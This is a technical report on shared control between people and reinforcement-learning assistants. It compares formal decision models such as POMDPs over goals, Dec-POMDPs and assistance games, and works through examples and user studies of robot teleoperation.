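# Shared control between humans and reinforcement-learning agents: modelling, training and testing

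## What shared control is and what its models need

In shared control, a person and an automatic controller act on the same system at the same time. For example, a surgeon and a robot can push on one instrument together, or a pilot and software can both steer one drone. Reddy (2018) traces the idea to Ray Goertz's remote manipulator arm of 1949 in *Shared autonomy via deep reinforcement learning*, an article for general readers.

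Training the automatic side by reinforcement learning is newer. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical score, and gradually chooses high-scoring actions more often. In this report, the assistant is the program that learns this way alongside a person. Many papers call it the copilot and call the person the pilot. Many also call shared control "shared autonomy", particularly when the assistant has to infer the person's goal.

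### One task, two controllers

In *A Topology of Shared Control Systems*, Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018) found no common definition of "shared control" in the publications that use the term. They counted 348 of these in the IEEE's engineering database for 1966 to 1999 and 2,078 for 2000 to 2016. They themselves define shared control as a human and a robot "interacting congruently in a perception-action cycle to perform a dynamic task", and add that the task must be one that "either the human or the robot could execute individually under ideal circumstances".

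A gas pedal that pushes back against the driver's foot is an everyday example of shared control. Adaptive cruise control measures the gap to the car ahead and adjusts the speed while the driver's foot rests. Engineers can instead use the same sensors to make the pedal push back as the gap closes. The driver and the controller then both act on the pedal at all times, and the driver immediately feels any disagreement. In good conditions, either could follow the car ahead alone.

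Several familiar arrangements fall outside the definition. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) describes direct teleoperation as mapping the user's inputs straight onto the robot's actions, which leaves the user with the whole burden of control. Full automation has no person in the loop. Abbink and colleagues exclude lane-departure buzzers, because they support perception but take no action, and stability systems that work faster than any human could. The boundaries are less clear in practice. *Tele-Traversability* (2026), on remotely driven ground robots, places a "safeguarded" mode between direct teleoperation and shared control, and lists supervised autonomy as a further mode.

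In shared control, human and computer act at the same time, whereas in traded control they take turns. Sheridan and Verplank drew this distinction in 1978 for undersea robots. It matters because most driver-assistance systems that take over part of the driving today, including cruise control, use traded control. Abbink and colleagues think traded control may be preferable when people have enough time to take back control, since they can safely attend to something else in the meantime. The researchers expect shared control to be useful where conditions change quickly and in ways the designers did not foresee.

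The evidence for that expectation is thin, as they admit, because researchers have mostly tested shared control in the conditions it was designed for. One exception they cite is a road study in heavy traffic around Minneapolis–Saint Paul. Drivers preferred the force-feedback pedal to both adaptive cruise control and unaided driving, mainly because they had to re-engage the cruise control whenever traffic slowed below 40 miles per hour. Their preference reflects annoyance and is weak evidence about safety. *Sharing but Not Caring* (2025), a user study with a simulated telepresence robot, compared shared control with a mode in which the robot drove itself until the operator pressed a button to take over, and found similar outcomes. We therefore can't assume that sharing control is better than trading it in general.

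People and robots also collaborate with separate bodies, for instance when they divide up an assembly job. In *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safety-Aware Haptic Shared Control in Surgical Robotics*, Zhang, Handwerker and Varga (2026) distinguish that kind of work, which mostly concerns who does which task and in what order, from their own set-up, which adds a human force and a robot force at the tip of one instrument. A person with her own body generally gets the movement she chose. When she shares a body with an assistant, its output changes what her own hand seems to do, and she may push harder, or give up and let go. Experiments with separate bodies cannot show how people react to sharing one.

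Studies of separate-body coordination, in which the human and the agent each control their own body, remain relevant to part of the shared-control problem. In both settings, the learner has to act well alongside someone whose decisions it cannot observe directly, and its designers have to choose which partners it trains with. Researchers therefore use some of the same methods in both. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) applied a single framework to shared-control teleoperation and human–robot teaming. It reported faster completion and fewer collisions between user and robot, among other gains, compared with an approach that predicts the user's goal before assisting. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (Sha, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes an assistant for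 robotic assembly, cites work on separate-body coordination by Micah Carroll and colleagues when discussing how to imitate a human pilot.

### The vocabulary, with a small spacecraft

Lunar Lander is a simple video game often used to test learning algorithms. A craft starts at the top of the screen with a random push, and the player fires its engines to land it gently on a pad. The standard version is part of Gymnasium, an open software library.

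The *state* is the information about the present situation that affects what happens next. In Lunar Lander it consists of eight numbers: the craft's horizontal and vertical position, its velocity in each direction, its tilt, its rate of turning, and two yes-or-no values for whether each leg touches the ground. An *action* is a move the agent can make at each step. Lunar Lander has four: do nothing, or fire the left, main or right engine. The *reward* is a number the agent receives after every step. It rises as the craft gets closer to the pad and slows down, and it falls as the craft tilts. Each leg on the ground adds 10 points, each frame of main-engine thrust subtracts 0.3, and each frame of side-engine thrust subtracts 0.03. A safe landing adds 100 points and a crash subtracts 100. Gymnasium counts an *episode*, or one attempt, as a solution if it scores at least 200 points.

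These, together with the probabilities of moving from one state to another, make up a *Markov decision process* (MDP). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The lander fits this well, since its next position depends on where it is, how it is moving and which engine fires, regardless of how it got there.

A *policy*, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state; "fire the main engine whenever the craft is low and falling fast" is a fragment of one. The *return* is the total reward from some moment onwards, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

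$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The *action value* $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ from then on. For a craft that is low and falling fast, firing the main engine costs 0.3 points now but may avert the loss of 100, so its action value is higher than that of doing nothing. The best achievable action values satisfy

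$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right],$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows. Q-learning, a widely used algorithm, starts from poor estimates and nudges them until the two sides roughly agree. It needs no equations of motion, only a great many attempts.

### Adding a pilot who knows where to land

In the standard game the pad never moves, so a program can learn to land without help. *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018), the paper behind Reddy's article, turns the game into a shared-control problem by moving the landing site to a random horizontal position in every episode and leaving that position out of the state. The human pilot can see the site, which is marked by two flags. The assistant receives the eight state numbers and the pilot's current key press, then selects the action that the craft executes. There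 are six actions in this version, because steering (left, right or off) combines with the main engine (on or off). An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds at 50 frames per second.

Neither the assistant nor a slow-reacting pilot does well alone. When the pilot never touched the controls, the assistant crashed in only 16% of episodes but reached the right site in under 3%. A simulated pilot that had the site's coordinates but reacted slowly reached it in 15% of episodes and crashed in 75%. Together they succeeded in 29% of episodes and crashed in 19%. A near-optimal simulated pilot with the coordinates succeeded in 72%, so the assistant made up for only part of the slow reactions. The case meets the Abbink definition only if "ideal circumstances" include telling the assistant where to land.

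Not all papers that report Lunar Lander results use the same version of the problem. *Shared Control with Black Box Agents using Oracle Queries* (Avraham and Mirsky, 2024) uses a version with no secret landing site, in which the operator chooses an engine and the assistant decides only whether fuel flows to it. Its success rates are not comparable with those from the version that has a secret landing site.

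When part of the state is out of the assistant's sight, the MDP becomes a *partially observable* one, and the natural thing to keep track of is a *belief*: a probability for each possible value of the hidden fact, given everything observed so far. Here the hidden fact is the landing site $g$, and the pilot's key presses are the evidence. If $\pi_h(a^h \mid s, g)$ is the pilot's policy, meaning the probability of pressing $a^h$ in state $s$ when the site is $g$, then Bayes' rule updates the belief $b$ after each press:

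$$b_{t+1}(g) \propto b_t(g)\,\pi_h(a^h_t \mid s_t, g).$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the site is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and that the pilot steers towards the correct side 80% of the time. One press to the left raises the belief in the left site from 50% to 80%. A second raises it to 94%.

### The part nobody can write down

That calculation works only if the 80% is right and the presses are independent. Reddy and colleagues' slow pilot repeats its previous action with probability 0.85, whatever the situation. Its second press to the left is therefore mostly repetition and adds little evidence, so the correct belief after it is about 82%. An assistant with the wrong model of the pilot would be far too confident, and might commit to the left side before the pilot had clearly indicated it.

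A researcher can look up the 0.85 for a simulated pilot but has no such figure for a real person. Avraham and Mirsky call the human policy a "black box". For example, a car's controller can detect that the driver wants to change lanes but has no access to the rule by which she decides. Earlier formal work, including that of Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, assumed that the assistant had a model of the user's behaviour for each goal. Reddy and colleagues dropped this assumption in most of their experiments. They treated the person as part of the environment and her key presses as another sensor reading, and trained a neural network to learn from the reward what the presses meant.

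This removes the need to write the human policy down. The assistant's best action still depends on it. If the assistant's input is the pair $(s, a^h)$, the equation for its action values becomes, approximately,

$$Q^*(s,a^h,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a^{h\prime},a')\right],$$

where $a^{h\prime}$ is whatever the pilot presses next. The expectation therefore runs over the pilot's behaviour as well as over the physics, and a different pilot means different values for the same spacecraft. (It is approximate because a single key press does not reveal the landing site.) The effect can be drastic. One simulated pilot signalled the direction of the site with the side engines and never used the main one. An assistant that had learned with this pilot landed successfully in 46% of episodes with it, while an assistant that had learned with the slow pilot never did.

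People also change their behaviour in response to the assistant. Reddy and colleagues point out that a person whose commands the system keeps ignoring loses the feedback she needs to give good ones. Sha and colleagues list as a limitation of their work that users may develop new strategies when they have an assistant. So even a perfect record of how a person flies alone would not be enough to predict how she flies with help.

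The obvious remedy is to train the assistant with real people, but it needs a lot of practice. In the simulated Lunar Lander experiments, training took between 236 and 800 episodes. The human participants played 20 practice episodes and then 30 in each condition, which was feasible only because the assistant had already learned the basics without a pilot. Eight hundred episodes would take at most four and a half hours, which a patient volunteer might tolerate once. But the simulated results average over ten separate training runs, and any change to the reward would mean starting again. Reddy calls the amount of data the method needs a "major weakness".

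Human data is even harder to collect on physical robots. For the real peg-insertion task in *FlashBack* (2025), two experienced operators spent an hour recording 180 demonstrations, which came to 62,000 steps, compared with 200,000 for each simulated task. Because the *FlashBack* assistant learns from recordings of competent behaviour, the operators did not have to sit through the early failures of trial-and-error learning. Sha and colleagues, who do use trial and error, describe training with people in the loop as costly and hard to scale. Their user study alone took more than 20 hours with sixteen participants.

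Researchers therefore mostly train the assistant with a simulated partner, a program that presses the keys in the person's place. It may be a skilled player with added delay or random mistakes, or, as in the work of Sha and colleagues, a model built from less than five minutes of recorded human control. Such a partner is available for as long as training takes. However, its behaviour replaces the human policy in the equation above, so the assistant learns the best actions for that partner, and a high training score is not evidence that the partner resembles a person.

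## Choosing a decision process for two controllers

Before training starts, the designer of an assistant has to settle what the assistant can observe, whether it shares the person's reward, and whether the person's behaviour stays the same. Different answers lead to different formal models, and some are so much harder to solve that researchers usually choose one that leaves out something about the person.

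An invented example shows the differences. A marker starts in the middle of a corridor of five cells, numbered −2 to 2. The goal is equally likely to be at either end, and only the person knows which. At every step she presses left or right, and each press points towards the goal with probability $p = 0.8$, independently of her earlier presses. The assistant sees the press and decides which way the marker moves. The episode stops when the marker reaches either end.

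### When both controllers see everything

Suppose a flag marked the goal for both of them. The corridor would then be a *multi-agent MDP*, a model that Boutilier (1996), in *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes*, described as a cooperative game whose players share one utility function. For a person and an assistant it is the tuple

$$\langle S, A^h, A, T, R, \gamma \rangle.$$

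$S$ is the set of states, and $A^h$ and $A$ are the sets of actions available to the person and the assistant. $T(s' \mid s, a^h, a)$ is the probability of the next state given the current state and both actions, $R(s, a^h, a)$ is the reward they share, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Both agents see the whole state. In shared control, $T$ includes the physics and the combination rule, which is the function that turns the two inputs into one executed action.

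This model suits tasks in which neither controller has private information, such as the standard Lunar Lander game with its pad in a fixed place. If the two could agree on a plan beforehand, they would act as a single agent choosing pairs of actions, and any method for ordinary MDPs would work. Without such an agreement, they can fail even if each follows an optimal plan. For example, an obstacle may be dead ahead, with equally good paths on either side. If the person steers left and the assistant steers right, the inputs cancel and the craft hits the obstacle. Boutilier discusses imposing conventions in advance and learning to coordinate as remedies. A programmer can build a convention into the assistant, but the person has to learn it from someone or discover it.

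A *Markov game* gives each agent its own reward function, $R^h$ and $R^a$, and otherwise keeps the same components. Farina's lecture notes, *Topics in Multiagent Learning* (2024), trace it to Lloyd Shapley's 1953 generalisation of the MDP. It is the right model when the person and the assistant should be penalised for different things. For example, pushing a stiff joystick tires the person but not the assistant, and a designer may penalise the assistant, but not the person, for each command the assistant overrides. When the rewards differ, there is no single total to maximise. The usual substitute is an equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither side can gain by changing only its own policy, and a game can have several equilibria.

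Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied two agents with directly opposed goals. The human and the agent in shared control rarely have such goals, so his algorithm is of little direct use here. His description of the ordinary MDP is more relevant, in which only one agent adapts and any other agent has to be part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. Much of the work on learned assistants makes this simplification.

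### When part of the state belongs to the person

Avraham and Mirsky start from the multi-agent MDP and split its state in two. Their *shared system* is

$$\langle S^C \times S^E,\; A^C \times A^E,\; T,\; R \rangle,$$

where $C$ stands for the control, meaning the assistant, and $E$ for the black box, meaning the person. The assistant sees $S^C$ and cannot see $S^E$. The reward depends on the joint state alone. Transitions in their paper are deterministic, though they note that the definition extends to random ones.

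In the lane-changing example, the driver chooses *change* or *stay*, and the car chooses *allow* or *restrict*. If the car chooses *allow*, the driver's choice takes effect. If it chooses *restrict*, the system proceeds as though the driver had chosen *stay*.

Avraham and Mirsky call their model a multi-agent MDP, but they use the name loosely, since a controller that cannot see $S^E$ faces a partially observable problem. They also compare it to a *hidden-mode* MDP, in which the environment's behaviour depends on a mode the agent cannot observe. The model suits a designer who has no list of possible goals and no theory of how the person decides. However, the assistant must learn what a command means from experience alone, and sometimes experience cannot help. In one of their test systems, the black box makes a hidden random choice, and the assistant must later pick the path that matches it.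 Past episodes do not help to predict this choice, and the assistant struggles to succeed more than half the time. Avraham and Mirsky therefore let the assistant ask an "oracle" about the best next action. In this test system, the answers it collects during training are also no use later, because each episode brings a new random choice.

### Folding the person into the environment

Suppose the person follows a fixed policy $\pi_h(a^h \mid s)$ and the assistant must choose its action before seeing hers. From the assistant's side, the chance of reaching $s'$ is an average over everything she might do:

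$$\bar{T}(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{a^h} \pi_h(a^h \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a^h, a).$$

The expected reward is the same kind of average:

$$\bar{R}(s, a) = \sum_{a^h} \pi_h(a^h \mid s)\, R(s, a^h, a).$$

Both quantities now depend only on the present state and the assistant's action. That is all an MDP requires, so the two-controller problem has become a single-agent one in which the person is a source of randomness in the environment.

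In most shared-control systems the assistant sees the command first, so the command becomes part of the state, as it did for the Lunar Lander assistant:

$$\tilde{T}(s', a^{h\prime} \mid s, a^h, a) = T(s' \mid s, a^h, a)\, \pi_h(a^{h\prime} \mid s').$$

The current reward no longer needs averaging, since the assistant knows what the person has just done.

Seeing the command can't make the best achievable result worse, because an assistant can always ignore it. In symbols,

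$$\max_a \sum_{a^h} \pi_h(a^h \mid s)\, Q(s, a^h, a) \;\le\; \sum_{a^h} \pi_h(a^h \mid s)\, \max_a Q(s, a^h, a).$$

On the left, the assistant picks one action for all possible commands, and on the right it picks an action for each command. The two sides are equal only when a single action is best whatever the person does. The gain is larger when the person knows something the assistant doesn't, because the command is then also evidence about it. In the corridor, an assistant that had to commit to one end before the first press would be right half the time, while one that waits for that press can be right 80% of the time.

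### When only the goal is hidden

The person's policy in the corridor depends on her goal, so averaging over her presses gives a single-agent problem in which only the goal is hidden. This problem, also called a *hidden-goal MDP*, is a POMDP with state $(s, g)$, where the goal $g$ never changes. Javdani and colleagues used this model for a robot arm in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*. They assumed that the user has a fixed goal, pursues it without considering what the robot might do, and acts before the robot at each step.

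The corridor is small enough to work through by hand. Each press updates the belief as in the earlier landing-site calculation. A left press cancels a right press, so the belief depends only on the difference between the two counts. If the assistant passes every press through, this difference is also the marker's position, so the assistant needs no further memory.

Consider the presses two at a time. Both are correct with probability $p^2$, and the marker reaches the goal. Both are wrong with probability $q^2$, where $q = 1 - p$, and it reaches the other end. Otherwise it is back in the middle with nothing learned, and the process starts again. Passing presses through therefore succeeds with probability

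$$\frac{p^2}{p^2 + q^2} = \frac{0.64}{0.68} = 0.941$$

and takes $2/(p^2 + q^2) = 2.94$ steps on average. An assistant can instead take over after the first press and carry the marker to the end that the press pointed at. That succeeds with probability 0.80 and always takes two steps.

Whether passing through or taking over is better depends on the penalty for each step. Suppose success gives a reward of 1 and each step a penalty of $c$. Passing through then has an expected return of $0.941 - 2.94c$ and taking over has $0.80 - 2c$, so taking over is better only if $c$ exceeds 0.15, meaning the person would give up more than 15 percentage points of success probability to save one step. An assistant trained with a high step penalty would learn to take over early, which would be correct behaviour under its reward.

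### Hindsight optimisation

A real robot arm moves continuously among many possible targets, and nobody can compute the exact solution of its POMDP. Javdani and colleagues used an approximation called *hindsight optimisation*, also known as QMDP. They work with costs, so lower is better. Let $V_g^\pi(x)$ be the expected total cost of following policy $\pi$ from position $x$ when the goal is $g$. The exact problem is to find one policy that does well on average over the goals, given the belief $b$:

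$$V^*(b) = \min_\pi \sum_g b(g)\, V^\pi_g(x).$$

Hindsight optimisation swaps the order of the two operations. It finds the best policy for each goal separately and then averages the results:

$$V^{HS}(b) = \sum_g b(g)\, \min_\pi V^\pi_g(x).$$

$V^{HS}(b)$ is the cost the robot would face if it learned the goal at the next moment. In practice, the robot can't count on learning it that soon, so $V^{HS}(b) \le V^*(b)$. The robot computes each action's cost under each goal, weights those costs by its belief, and takes the action with the lowest total. If it is unsure which of two cups is the goal and both are ahead of it, moving forward has a low cost for either goal, so it moves forward.

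In the corridor, this optimism can lead to worse decisions. Suppose the first press was to the right, the marker is at cell 1, and the person then presses left, which returns the belief to 50–50. The assistant can finish at the right-hand end, which is worth $0.5 - c$, or take a step back to the middle. Hindsight optimisation values the middle at $1 - 2c$, as if the goal were about to become known, so it finishes only when $c$ exceeds 0.25. The true break-even point is 0.15, so for step costs between 0.15 and 0.25 it keeps sending the marker back when finishing would be better.

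Another weakness is that the method never acts to gain information, because it assumes the information will arrive anyway. Javdani and colleagues think this is acceptable because the user supplies commands all the time. Deliberate information gathering would mean moving the arm to wherever the user's reaction would reveal most, and they cite work suggesting that people find it frustrating to serve as a source of answers. An exact solution of the corridor would do something similar if steps carried no penalty. The assistant would move the marker back and forth around the middle, counting presses, until it was almost certain of the goal. Its success rate would approach 100% in theory, but a real person who saw that the marker wasn't following her presses would be unlikely to keep pressing at a steady 80%.

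For the robot arm, the researchers wrote the user's cost function by hand. The cost is constant while the hand is far from a target and shrinks steadily once the hand is close, because they had seen users hurry towards an object and slow down to align with it. An object can have several targets, such as the 16 grasp poses they defined for a ball. The robot computes its costs as if the user were about to leave it to finish the task alone. This assumption is false, but it removes the user's policy from the cost calculation and lets the system respond 50 times a second.

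The robot bases its belief about the user's goal only on the user's commands. The more efficiently a command moves the robot towards a goal, the more it counts as evidence for that goal. If the robot's own motion also counted, drifting towards the cup would strengthen its belief that the user wanted the cup, which would make it drift faster.

### How people got on with it

Javdani and colleagues compared their method with *blending*, in which the robot predicts one goal and mixes its own action for that goal into the user's command. The robot's action gets more weight as its confidence in the prediction grows. Ten people who had experience in robotics but were new to the system steered a robot arm with two joysticks to grasp a canteen, a block and a cup, once each with each method.

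People finished faster with hindsight optimisation than with blending ($F(1,9) = 12.98$, $p = 0.006$) and moved the joysticks less ($F(1,9) = 7.76$, $p = 0.021$), but they felt less in control ($p = 0.007$). One participant said they were a little faster with it, but added, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own." When asked whether they would like to use each system, participants gave hindsight optimisation an average of 4.10 out of 7 and blending 4.90. When they compared the two directly, on a scale from 1 for blending to 7 for hindsight optimisation, the average was 2.90. Neither preference was statistically significant, but a study of ten people could easily miss a real dislike of hindsight optimisation.

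The preference reversed in a harder task, in which participants positioned a fork above one of three bites of food. Their joystick controlled only two of the arm's six directions of movement at a time, and they pressed a button to switch between them. The researchers recruited 23 able-bodied people and analysed data from 22. Each participant made five attempts with each of four methods: direct teleoperation, blending, hindsight optimisation and full autonomy, in which the robot chose the bite itself.

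Hindsight optimisation led to more successes than direct control ($p = 0.021$) and blending ($p = 0.0498$, only just significant). It was also faster than both ($p < 0.001$), and eight of the 22 users never had to switch modes with it. Blending did not significantly improve on direct control in successes, time or mode switches. Full autonomy was the fastest but no more successful on average than hindsight optimisation, and one participant complained that it had ignored the marshmallow they wanted. This time people ranked hindsight optimisation above blending ($p = 0.006$), even though they again felt less in control with it.

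The researchers attribute the result to when each method began to help. The hard part was turning the fork to point downwards, which came first and was the same for every bite. Hindsight optimisation helped with this straight away. Blending gave no help until its predictor reached high enough confidence, which took 29.4 seconds on average, and confidence was too low for 69% of the time.

That explanation is plausible, but it limits what the comparison can show. The blending system measured confidence by the distance to the nearest target, so it could give little help far from the food, whatever the user's commands suggested. A version with a better measure of confidence might have started helping sooner. The study is therefore good evidence that early help for several goals at once is useful, but weaker evidence that this requires a POMDP. The study also used no reinforcement learning, since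 the researchers calculated the costs directly from their hand-written function.

The feeding task also exposed a gap in the model. The camera sometimes misjudged where a bite was, and when users tried to correct the fork, the robot kept pulling it back to the wrong place. The robot's belief covered three bites at three recorded positions and assigned no probability to a recorded position being wrong, so steering could not move the target to the bite's real position. A designer who uses this model has to make sure the list of possible goals contains the real one.

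A gift-wrapping task with 28 participants tested the method when the person and robot had separate bodies. The robot stamped boxes while the person tied ribbons round them. People spent less time in collision with the robot than under the alternatives ($p < 0.05$) and less time idle. Results for total completion time were mixed, because a robot that instead commits to one predicted goal can then use a better motion planner.

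### When the person adapts

The grasping study contradicted the assumption that users ignore the assistance. People who liked hindsight optimisation let the robot do most of the task and gave only enough input to direct it to the right object. One of them gave no input along one of the three axes because the robot was already moving that way, but did steer along that axis when using blending.

This breaks the reduction to a single-agent problem, because the averages $\bar{T}$ and $\bar{R}$ exist only if the state determines how likely each command is. Suppose the person trusts the assistant in one episode but no longer trusts it in the next. Her commands will differ even if the arm is in the same position and the goal is the same. The next state then depends on the history as well as on the current state and action, so the process is no longer an MDP.

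The formal repair is to put whatever has changed into the state. Let $m$ stand for the person's internal state, for example her trust, her fatigue or her idea of what the assistant will do next, and let $M$ describe how it changes. Then

$$\bar{T}(s', m' \mid s, m, a) = \sum_{a^h} \pi_h(a^h \mid s, m)\, T(s' \mid s, a^h, a)\, M(m' \mid m, s, a^h, a),$$

and the process is Markov again. Sometimes $m$ is simple. The slow Lunar Lander pilot tends to repeat its last key press, so the last key press is all that $m$ needs to contain. With real people $m$ is invisible, which turns the problem into a POMDP with a larger hidden part, and nobody knows $M$. The assistant's own actions also change $m$, so a good assistant has to consider what its behaviour teaches the person. Javdani and colleagues cite a model by Nikolaidis and colleagues that estimates, during the task, how readily a user changes goals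 in response to assistance. They judge it more general than their own but intractable when states and actions are continuous.

Yousefi, Chen and Sharf (2023), in *Hierarchical Planning and Policy Shaping Shared Autonomy for Articulated Robots*, tried to learn the hidden part of the operator's state from data. Their machine is a feller-buncher, a vehicle with a large hydraulic arm that cuts and gathers trees. They argue that the operator's policy should not, in general, be treated as a function of the assistant's state, because nobody has access to how the operator perceives the situation. They define the operator's state as the pair $(s, z)$ and train a neural network to compute $z$, which is a few numbers. The network's inputs are recent states, the operator's recent actions, and how far those actions were from a reference agent's. The assistant then acts on the command, $z$ and the machine's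 state. They also suggest that Reddy and colleagues got poorer results from raw key presses than from inferred goals because a single press carries no history.

They report good results across operators of different skill and cooperativeness. From a summary of recent behaviour, the assistant can infer how noisy or skilled an operator currently is. But the summary does not supply $M$, so it gives no rule for how the operator will respond to the assistant's next action.

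In the corridor, with a step cost of 0.10 and every press 80% reliable, passing presses through is worth 0.65 and taking over is worth 0.60. Training with that partner therefore produces an assistant that passes presses through. But a person who knows that the assistant will take over after her first press might take more care with it and get it right 95% of the time. Taking over would then be worth 0.75, more than either policy achieves with the 80% partner. An assistant that trains only with the 80% partner cannot discover this, because the better result requires both the person and the assistant to change.

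### Planning for both sides at once

The most general cooperative model gives each agent its own partial view. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, define the two-agent *decentralised POMDP* (Dec-POMDP) by

$$\langle S, A_1, A_2, P, R, \Omega_1, \Omega_2, O \rangle$$

together with a fixed number of steps. $P$ gives the transition probabilities and $R$ the shared reward. At each step agent 1 receives an observation from $\Omega_1$ and agent 2 one from $\Omega_2$, with probabilities given by $O$. Each agent's policy maps its own history of observations to an action, and the task is to find the pair of policies with the highest expected return. It is the natural model when the person and the assistant each perceive something the other misses, as when an operator watches a camera image while the robot feels contact forces.

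Dec-POMDPs are hard to solve because there are so many possible policies. With two possible observations, two actions and ten steps, one agent has 1,023 possible histories and so $2^{1023}$ possible policies, a number with 308 digits. Each agent's best choice also depends on what the other will do after histories the first cannot see. Algorithms can solve an ordinary MDP in time polynomial in its size. POMDPs are PSPACE-complete, so most theorists believe no such algorithm exists for them. Bernstein and colleagues proved that none exists for Dec-POMDPs, which are hard for nondeterministic exponential time even with two agents, and even when the two sets of observations together reveal the whole state, as they would in the corridor. This is a worst-case result, so small or specially structured problems can still be manageable.

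Shared control often has a helpful structure: the person's goal is the only secret. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a model around this, now usually called an *assistance game*:

$$\langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle.$$

$H$ denotes the human, and a superscript $R$ denotes the robot. $\Theta$ is the set of possible reward parameters, and $P_0$ gives the probabilities of the starting state and parameter. At the start, only the human observes the reward parameter $\theta$. The human and robot then both see the state and each other's actions, and they receive the same reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$.

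Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this game reduces to a POMDP with one decision maker and only $|S| \cdot |\Theta|$ hidden states. The decision maker is like a coordinator who doesn't know $\theta$ and gives the robot an action and the human an action for every value $\theta$ might have. At least one optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about $\theta$. The corridor would have ten hidden states, five cells times two goals. But the number of possible instructions grows quickly with the number of goals. With ten possible goals and two keys, there are 1,024 ways to tell the human what to press. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the reduced problem can still be very hard.

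The hidden-goal POMDP treats the person as part of the environment, whereas the assistance game treats her as a decision maker who can benefit from being understood. *AssistanceZero*, discussed below, counts both models as assistance games, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues regard this difference as crucial, because only a decision maker has an incentive to teach.

One of their examples concerns paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1 - \theta$. The human first makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If $\theta = 0.52$, she slightly prefers paperclips, and working alone she would make two of them, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that starts by treating all values of $\theta$ as equally likely would infer from two paperclips that she prefers them, perhaps strongly, and make 90 more, worth 46.8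 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot infers that she is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.04 on her own items and gains 3.2 on the robot's. A joystick user makes the same trade when she exaggerates her first movement to make her intent clearer to the robot.

The same incentive is a reason for caution, because an ideal player in the corridor would never make a mistake. An optimal pair of policies therefore excludes slips like the 20% of wrong key presses. The result describes what two agents could achieve if they coordinated perfectly in advance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a real system must also cope with failures to coordinate and with uncertainty about the other agent's strategy.

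Later work has reduced the difficulty in different ways. *AssistanceZero* (2025) notes that earlier studies had about ten or fewer possible reward parameters, and it tackles an environment with roughly $10^{400}$. For simplicity, its human policy depends only on the state and the goal, which leaves out a person who changes her behaviour after watching the assistant. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives an exact solution for problems in which a single step can resolve the robot's uncertainty. Hindsight optimisation treats every problem as if this were true. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), both sides learn over repeated rounds, and the assistant chooses its action after seeing the human's. Neither side's policy takes a changing physical state as input, so the setting is closer to command and response than to steering.

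### Which model to use

For most shared-control tasks, the POMDP over the goal is a sensible starting point, with the current command among the assistant's inputs. It needs a list of possible goals and a model of how people pursue them. If there is no such list, the shared system is a more accurate description. If pilot tests show that people change their behaviour once they have help, the designer should add an internal state, even a crude one such as the last few commands. The assistance game is worth its extra difficulty when users will get to know the assistant well enough to signal to it on purpose. A Markov game is necessary only when the two sides have different rewards.

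| Model | Who knows the goal | Who learns or adapts | Who sees what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent MDP | Both | Either or both, towards one shared reward | Both see the whole state |
| Shared system (Avraham and Mirsky) | The person; the assistant has no list of goals | The assistant; the person is a black box | The assistant sees only its own part of the state |
| Markov game | Both, in the standard form; each has its own reward | Either or both | Both see the whole state |
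| Dec-POMDP | Whoever's observations reveal it | A planner computes both policies together | Each has a private, partial view |
| POMDP over the goal | The person | The assistant infers the goal; the person's policy is fixed | The assistant sees everything except the goal, usually including the current command |
| Assistance game | The person | The assistant infers the goal; the person may teach | Both see the state and each other's actions; only the person sees the goal |

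## Combining two inputs into one action

The transition function $T(s' \mid s, a^h, a)$ takes an action from the person and one from the assistant, but most machines accept only one command at a time. A car has one steering angle, and the Lunar Lander craft has one engine setting. The combination rule $f$ gives the executed action $u$:

$$u = f(s, a^h, a), \qquad T(s' \mid s, a^h, a) = P(s' \mid s, u).$$

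Here $P$ describes the physics alone. Changing the rule changes $T$, and so the assistant's best policy, even though the machine is the same. For example, if the rule averages two steering commands and the person steers straight ahead, the assistant must output 0.4 to turn the craft by 0.2, and training under this rule teaches it to do so. If the designer later executes the assistant's output directly, the craft will turn twice as hard as it should.

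Yousefi and colleagues distinguish rules that combine the two inputs in parallel from series arrangements, where the assistant receives the person's command and only the assistant's output goes to the machine, so the rule is $u = a$. Reddy and colleagues' Lunar Lander assistant and hindsight optimisation both work in series. The person then has only as much influence as the assistant's policy allows. Yousefi and colleagues note that series arrangements avoid the drawbacks of blending but need more computation. The other common rules restrict the assistant in ways that do not depend on what it has learned.

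### Vetoes and agreement

The lane-changing example from Avraham and Mirsky uses a veto:

$$u = \begin{cases} a^h & \text{if } a = \textit{allow} \\ \textit{stay} & \text{if } a = \textit{restrict.} \end{cases}$$

This rule prevents the car from changing into an occupied lane. But if a truck stops ahead and the driver doesn't react, the car cannot change lanes for her, however good its policy is. The rule also needs a safe default action. Staying in lane is safe when the next lane is occupied, but not when the driver's own lane is about to end.

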